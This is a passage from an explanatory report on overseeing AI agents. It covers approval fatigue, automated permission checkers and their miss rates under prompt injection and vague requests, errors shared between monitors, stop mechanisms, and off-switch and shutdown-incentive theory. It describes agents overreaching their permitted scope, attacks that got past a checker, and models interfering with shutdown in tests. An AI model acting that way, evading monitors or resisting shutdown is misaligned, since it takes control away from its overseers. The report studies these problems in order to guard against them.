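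Showing people their mistakes may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants after three tasks how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 27.8 per cent of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90 per cent of the people who noticed an attack after a persistent or interrupting warning said they would be more careful in future, which is evidence of their intentions rather than their later behaviour.

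Asking less often is the most popular remedy for approval fatigue, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, which does not prove that fewer prompts would have made them more careful. In Yan's experiment, the group with the model's help received 10 prompts instead of 18 and did not block more overreach. Even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the comparison is weak evidence about a full working day.

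*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as limited, with every request using some of it. In this model, a system that sends a person 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Choosing which requests to send is difficult because reviewers disagree about what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that suits one reviewer will therefore hide some requests that another would want to see.

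Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they did not test either measure. A firm could also measure its own catch rate with the method from Anthropic's experiment, by occasionally replacing a prompt with a harmful request that has no effect if approved. The clerk would then see harmful requests more than once a month and would learn of a wrong answer immediately.

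## Can a second AI model do the approving?

If people stop reading approval requests, a firm can send the requests to another AI model instead. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which appeared in March 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path between approving every command by hand and skipping the checks altogether. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

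### Fixed rules, a quick filter and a fuller check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the software handles each tool call:

1. The user's permission rules settle any call they match. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. The software lets through calls that only read, along with edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can review those edits in version control, which keeps earlier copies.
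3. A second model, the checker, gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the checker objects, it goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The last step exists to rescue harmless calls. It cannot catch anything that the quick filter has already let through.

The checker's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including destroying data, sending it to outsiders and weakening security. The checker must also treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a software project) does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

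### What the checker reads

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not receive tool outputs, where attackers plant instructions. A separate scanner checks these outputs and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

In the invoice example, the checker would see the clerk's request to pay and a transfer to a particular account, but not the invoice. Hidden text in the invoice could not influence the checker, but the checker also could not determine whether the account number came from the firm's supplier records or from a fraudster's document. Anthropic accepts this limitation. In its tests, the checker got worse at catching overreach when it was also shown the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the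 least overreach when shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic has since given the checker a few facts that the software itself collects, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### After a block

When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and is told to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the person again. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes.

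In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, because nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. This keeps a mistaken block from stopping a long job, but it weakens the protection against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want.

### Anthropic's error rates

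In March, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real overreaching actions, or about nine of them. The quick filter alone missed 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. The fuller check therefore greatly reduced interruptions but missed more overreaching actions.

With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

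The August figures come from other tests. In the experiment where human testers caught 13.6 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89 per cent (937) of the same commands. Keeping the testers as a second check would have added little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the checker against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo tested it again with a second set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

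These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The 0.4 per cent is how often auto mode blocks harmless work. The 17 per cent concerns real overreach, which can look like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far. The August commands were clearly dangerous, so an unchanged checker might well have missed fewer of them. Apollo designed its attacks to expose weaknesses, so its miss rate is a poor estimate for ordinary use. By the second test, Anthropic had also worked on stopping some of those attacks, which lowers the combined figure.

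The amount of harm that gets through also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful. If the agent overreaches in ten of every 10,000 calls, then at the March rates the approving model would wrongly block about 40 calls, correctly block eight and miss two. Five of every six blocks would be mistakes, and users could get into the habit of overriding them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

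Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

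Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of all sessions that its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the figures would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the risk was the same.

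People may also choose different modes for different tasks. Some "manual" sessions may have involved little human approval. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules, which could reduce harm even if the checker had poor judgement. The sample is good evidence that manual approval does not reliably prevent serious harm, but it cannot establish the risk per session or how much of the difference the checker caused.

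### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a reviewing model approves or refuses requests to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

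In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had already approved. Users may have approved them out of habit, so the figure is weak evidence that the reviewer was right to approve them.

The reviewer sees more than Claude Code's checker does. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to planted text and the agent's own arguments. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

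Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products under prompt injection. In July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so the checker had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

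### An outside test with vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they gave Claude Code 128 administration tasks from AmPermBench, a benchmark they had built. The tasks involved cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files or old branches, and many requests were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of work tickets when some of those jobs belonged to colleagues. The agent attempted 142 actions outside the permitted scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81 per cent.

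The checker never received 51 of those actions because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. These files recorded which jobs or stored objects existed, and the agent edited them when the usual command was unavailable. Of the 91 actions that did reach the checker, it missed 64, or 70 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed.

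Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17 per cent. Anthropic's cases came from real work, while AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side to test the boundary between them.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the tasks on newer products and found another reason for the gap. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54 per cent), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93 per cent), and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80 per cent). Of these 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. For instance, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files when the request had not mentioned ownership.

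Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and wrongful blocks also became less common. Switching to a stronger checking model did not have this effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82. Claude Code's fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

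The missing rules do not entirely excuse the checkers' errors, since a checker can refuse when a job's owner is unclear. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name. Anthropic says auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to somebody else. Yet in Ji and colleagues' job-cancelling tasks, the checker allowed 15 of the 30 out-of-scope actions it reviewed.

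Codex's misses are partly due to OpenAI designing Auto-review for a different purpose, which was to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects to be limited or reversible. A reviewer like this may prevent serious harm while allowing a good deal of overreach.

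The experiment also shows a drawback of hiding tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, so a checker that has been given the ownership rule still cannot apply it without looking up the owner. Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure with nine models, and checkers that were given the rules but could not read tool results missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4 per cent when they could also read the results.

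Clear instructions helped the agents even more. When the three products reran the tasks with the scope stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the scope statements came from the answer key, and users will rarely describe their intentions so completely.

In the earlier payment example, where one payment in a thousand loses $10,000, a checker's estimated value depends heavily on which test supplies the error rates. With the March rates, a checker would prevent an average loss of $8.30 per payment and waste 8 cents by refusing good payments. With AmPermBench's overall rates, it would prevent $1.90 and waste about $4. Neither set of rates comes from payments, so a firm would have to test the checker on its own requests, including vague ones.

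### Shared blind spots

A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) sets out the limits for two models that judge the same claims. If their error rates are a and b, the share of false claims that both accept lies between these values, unless their errors tend to avoid each other:

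a × b ≤ shared errors ≤ the smaller of a and b

Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions would both miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, and 10 per cent if their errors were identical. The paper measured a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors. At that correlation, both checkers would miss about 3.3 per cent, more than three times the rate for independent checkers. Using models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate the shared errors.

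Giving checkers different evidence may help more. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested rules for approving payments. At equal safety, a rule requiring approvals based on at least two separate records blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 per cent. For the suspicious invoice, one model reading the invoice and another reading the firm's own supplier records would be a better check than three models all reading the invoice.

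Claude Code's checker is somewhat independent of the agent because it does not read the documents that might have misled the agent. But both rely on the user's request, and AmPermBench showed that a vague request can mislead them both.

### Removing access instead

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in March that AI-based protection against prompt injection is non-deterministic. He preferred a sandbox, whose fixed rules limit what an agent can reach. Yang and colleagues found such inconsistency in Claude Code's checker, which judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

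By August, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions every few steps. He still pointed to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands it had missed, and wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that got past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives success rates of 60 to 80 per cent, each from only five runs. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the earlier result of zero in 720 did not mean auto mode was immune.

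A sandbox still restricts the agent when the checker is wrong. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network break the isolation. A firm also cannot remove access that the task requires. An agent that cancels stale jobs must be able to cancel jobs, but the firm can narrow that access. A credential that worked only on the user's own jobs would have prevented the agent from cancelling colleagues' jobs, however vague the request.

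OpenAI combines Auto-review with a sandbox and a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

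### Who is responsible for the approval?

When a checker approves an action that goes wrong, no person made that decision. Somebody chose auto mode or left the default in place, perhaps weeks earlier. Manual approval at least identifies a person who agreed to the action, even if they did not read the request.

Both products leave some decisions to people. In Claude Code's auto mode, an "ask" rule still prompts the user, and the checker by default blocks the agent from merging a code change that no human has approved. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer may refuse it again.

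If a firm sent only its large payments to the clerk, the clerk would be accountable for those, and whoever set the limit would be accountable for letting the checker decide on the rest.

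## What does it take to stop an agent in the middle of an action?

Human reviewers and automated checkers both let some harmful actions through. Once such an action has begun, only an interrupt can limit the damage, and with software the damage may be complete within seconds.

### The timing condition

Before an agent stops, a person or a program has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and make the agent halt. An interrupt prevents permanent harm only if

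detection time + decision time + halting time < time until the harm is irreversible

Engineers who design industrial plants call the right-hand side the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that will follow if no safety system acts.

Suppose an agent cleaning up a customer database with no backup starts deleting live records at ten per second. If a person takes 20 seconds to stop it, the agent will have deleted 200 records. An automatic limit of 50 deletions would stop it after five seconds.

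In practice, the loss would be somewhat more than 50. If the software counts deletions once a second and the agent takes another second to halt, up to 20 more records could disappear. The firm therefore has to set the limit below the loss it can accept:

limit = acceptable loss − speed × (time between checks + halting time)

With an acceptable loss of 50 records, the limit should be 30. If the formula gives zero or less, no interrupt will be fast enough. For example, a single database command can delete every record at once, so the firm needs a permission rule or an approval gate that applies before the command runs.

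A limit also catches damage that is too slow to attract attention. An agent that wrongly deletes one record a minute overnight would destroy 480 in eight hours, but a limit of 30 deletions would stop it after half an hour. But the same limit would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 60 duplicates.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, cites an experiment in which a monitor flagged about 95 per cent of agents' violations before they happened, on average 3.7 steps ahead. At two seconds per step, that is about seven seconds of warning, which is ample for software but not for a person busy with something else.

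How long a person has to stop an agent also depends on how the firm sets it up. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does before it next involves them. The same model on the same task can therefore be easy to stop in one product and almost impossible in another.

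### The point of no return

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover as the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The instructor had noticed the danger and decided what to do in time, but could not reach the controls. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

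Such a system has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The highest speed from which a car can still stop is

v = √(2 × a × d)

where a is how hard it can brake and d is its distance from the wall. A car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second, and is 25 metres from the wall, must be travelling at no more than 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. If it is going faster, a perfectly reliable braking system will still be too late.

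Control engineers use this idea in a design called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. The module has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable, meaning that the simple controller could still take over and keep the machine safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to allow for the furthest the machine could move before the next check. The deletion limit of 30 includes the same kind of allowance.

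Simplex suits AI because the safety argument does not depend on the sophisticated controller. Engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they replace that controller with a more complex one, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller can be unverified if software checks its commands at runtime. In the paper's case study of groups of F-16s, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands.

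Recoverable states are harder to identify in an office than in flight, where equations describe how an aircraft falls. No equation predicts whether a supplier will act on a mistaken email within the next minute, so firms have to rely on rough substitutes, such as the number of deletions or the total paid in a day. For the invoice assistant, the simple controller might be a short program that blocks new payments and passes the remaining invoices to the clerk.

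People may switch off an interrupt that acts too readily. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, partly because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot said that pilots would probably do so after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. A programmer who loses an hour's work to a false alarm may similarly raise an agent's limit or remove it.

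### Keeping the stop separate

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, keep their safety systems apart from the systems that run production. The ordinary control system holds temperature and pressure at the desired values, and ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines it as performing no safety function. A second system, with sensors, logic and shutdown valves, brings the plant to a safe state if a measurement crosses a threshold. The process-safety standard from the IEC (2003), an international standards body for electrical equipment, includes requirements to prevent one cause from disabling several protections at once.

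If the ordinary controller and the safety system relied on the same temperature sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep heating the tank and the safety system would not intervene. A monitor that relies on an agent's progress reports has the same weakness. An agent that mistakes live records for duplicates will report that it is removing duplicates. If the monitor counts records directly from the database, the count does not depend on the agent's interpretation.

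In many plants, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards its safe state, so a broken safety system stops production instead of leaving it unprotected. A firm could copy this by giving its agent a credential that expires after a few minutes unless a separate program renews it. If that program crashed, the agent would lose its access.

The agent, or an attacker who controls it, must also be unable to alter the mechanism. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and staff discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. One defence is to put the safety controller and the switch on different hardware from the complex controller, as *S3A* (2012) does in a version of Simplex meant to withstand malware. A stop program that runs on the same computer as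 the agent, under the agent's account, lacks this protection, and the agent could accidentally end it with a command that closes all running programs.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule for brokers who send orders directly to exchanges. It requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset financial limits, before they reach the market. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it lacked such controls.

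According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that activated it. The old function was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

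Senior employees at Knight noticed unusually large positions building up in one account almost as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, which would have passed $2 million within the first second if they grew at a steady pace.

The monitoring screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so employees had to watch it and already know the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. This created what process safety engineers call a common-cause failure, because the fault that flooded the market with orders also made the screen inaccurate.

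Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the system first would have given them time to find the cause.

Before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

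### When stopping does harm

China's stock exchanges introduced an automatic stop, known as a circuit breaker, in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in an index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Both stops happened on 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rules. On 7 January, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

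The two thresholds were so close together that investors who saw the first pause had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before a second halt could stop them. Their selling helped push prices down to the second threshold. Chinese regulators acknowledged this "magnet effect" but did not consider the circuit breaker the main cause of the fall. American exchanges set their thresholds further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent.

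Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A running chemical process may keep heat and pressure under control, and an abrupt halt can release them. Perez explains that operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to rest before cutting it.

Designers need to choose in advance a safe halted state, in which the system can wait without causing further harm. For a car, this may be standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit.

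Software agents need a safe halted state too. Suppose the invoice assistant has to send €4,800 to a supplier and then mark the invoice as paid. If the clerk halts it between those steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. Work that the agent set in motion can also continue after it stops. Perez mentions scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and any helper agents it started may also keep running.

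To stop the assistant safely, the software would first withdraw its access to the bank, so that no new payment can begin. An assistant that first spent a minute tidying its records could make more payments in that minute. The software would then cancel scheduled tasks, halt any helpers and check with the bank what happened to payments already in progress. The next section covers repairing completed actions.

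The agent should then stay stopped. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "latched" safety systems, which keep control until a release condition is met, from "unlatched" ones, which return it once the immediate danger has passed. If a limit of 50 deletions resets every minute and the agent resumes each time, it can delete 3,000 records in an hour. A latched limit would keep the agent halted until somebody found out what went wrong.

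The sender of a stop command must also be verified. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The section on laws and company rules covers who may legally order a stop.

### The off-switch game

All these mechanisms work better if the agent does not resist them. An agent with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist even without a survival instinct. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it has been switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple game to work out when a robot would do better to leave its off switch alone.

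The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it does not know U. It has three options:

- It can act immediately, bypassing the human. This is worth the average value of the action, E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

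A human who judges perfectly would allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, and so would receive the larger of U and 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or 0, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than the alternatives.

Suppose the action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth

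0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the judge prevents the loss. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Waiting is worth more than 7 only if e, the human's error rate, is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the human is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 6.25, and a robot that cares only about the human's interests would do better to bypass the human.

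Human reviewers make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If d is the catch rate and f the wrongful refusal rate, as in the earlier rule for approval requests, and the reviewer's time is ignored, the robot does better by waiting when 2d > 9f. At the rates for the plainest approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment (d = 0.45, f ≈ 0.08), waiting would be barely better. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would be better only if they refused fewer than about 3 per cent of good actions. Inattentive approval therefore also gives the robot less reason to wait.

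Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is unsure whether the action is good and the human's decisions depend closely on whether it is.

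A robot that is certain about U learns nothing from the human, so any chance of human error is a reason not to wait for the human's decision. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot can be just as certain when it is wrong, and then nobody can correct it.

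They therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about what people want. But a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that too much certainty removes the robot's incentive to defer, while too much uncertainty makes it too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model to allow for humans with limited reasoning ability.

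The game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human, so it offers no reassurance about an agent with some other goal. It also assumes that the human's decision is the only new information available. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out more and make its own decision. Today's language-model agents do not choose actions by calculating U in this way, so the result is better evidence about how to design an agent than about how existing ones will behave.

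### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody designed it to. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted to protect it from the rain but also taught it to neglect the more important job. Another robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

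Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should end up behaving as though nobody will interrupt it again. In their design, an interruption temporarily replaces the action the agent chose with another, such as standing still. To the agent, it seems as if it chose the replacement itself.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. After each action, a common method called Q-learning updates its estimate of that action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. If a person halts the robot outside, the estimated value of the trip still includes the value of carrying in a box. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible.

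A similar method, Sarsa, updates its estimate using the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that action is a forced halt, the agent lowers its estimate of the trip's value. A small change fixes this by having the agent update its estimate with an action drawn from its normal behaviour instead of the forced one.

The proofs require some randomness in the interruptions at first, so that the agent still explores enough to learn the task. The chance that the button works can then rise towards certainty. The early unreliability is awkward in practice, because people need a stop button to work from the first day.

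Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the reward correctly describes the task, and left open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. One unsettled case they named was policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers usually train language models with methods of this kind, which the 2016 proofs do not cover.

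A safely interruptible agent also differs from the robot in the off-switch game, which treats a human's decision to stop it as evidence that its action was a bad idea. The safely interruptible agent is designed to learn nothing from an interruption, so the warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain and somebody will have to keep fetching it. It also has no reason to prepare for a halt by leaving its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that interruptions scheduled in advance, where such preparation would be useful, may need a completely different solution.

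### Agents that do not mind shutdown

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving an agent a reward to compensate for whatever it loses by being interrupted. If finishing a job is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0, a reward of 10 at shutdown makes it indifferent between the two. But if finishing becomes worth 10.1, the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown, and if the reward is slightly too high, it has a reason to cause one.

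The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed a way around this, using an agent that would prefer better results to worse ones among runs of the same length but have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. A small bonus for the longer run would not make the agent choose it, as it would if the agent valued the two equally. The invoice assistant would try to process as many invoices correctly as possible before shutdown, but would not give up even one of them to postpone the shutdown.

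Thornley's training method reduces the agent's reward each time it repeats a run of the same length. The agent then learns to choose between lengths at random while still performing well at each. The main uncertainty is whether a large model trained on small tasks would keep behaving this way when the stakes are higher. Perez notes that, according to Thornley's theorems, some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with a shutdown button.

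Perez also describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer that goes further by making shutdown the agent's main goal. A system too weak to shut itself down would do the useful work that its designers had set as a second goal. A system able to defeat its containment would switch itself off. Perez objects that this protects people only if the shutdown leads developers to stop building stronger systems.

In controlled tests, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but the scenarios were artificial, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

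Perez concludes that a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. An operator can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes. The clerk should therefore be able to withdraw the invoice assistant's access to the bank without sending the assistant a message.

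## Which actions can be undone afterwards?

Withdrawing the assistant's access to the bank prevents new payments but does not recover money already sent. People use "undo" for four different ways of repairing or preventing such damage.

| Kind of undo | Example | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | The firm replaces a damaged supplier database with last night's copy | Payments that relied on the damaged records; the old copy also lacks everything colleagues entered today |
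| Staging | The assistant edits a draft of the supplier records, and the real records change only when the clerk commits the draft | Anything the assistant read or sent elsewhere in the meantime; errors the clerk fails to spot |
| Delaying | The mail program waits a minute before sending, so that the clerk can cancel | Mistakes that nobody notices within the minute |
| Compensating | A supplier refunds a duplicate payment | Bank fees, and any trouble the missing money caused before the refund |

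Staging and delaying both hold a change back, but if the clerk does nothing, a staged change never takes effect, while a delayed one goes ahead. Once the bank has completed a €4,800 payment, the only remedy left is compensation, which usually depends on whether the money went to an honest supplier who will return it or a fraudster who won't.

### Three bookings and one failure

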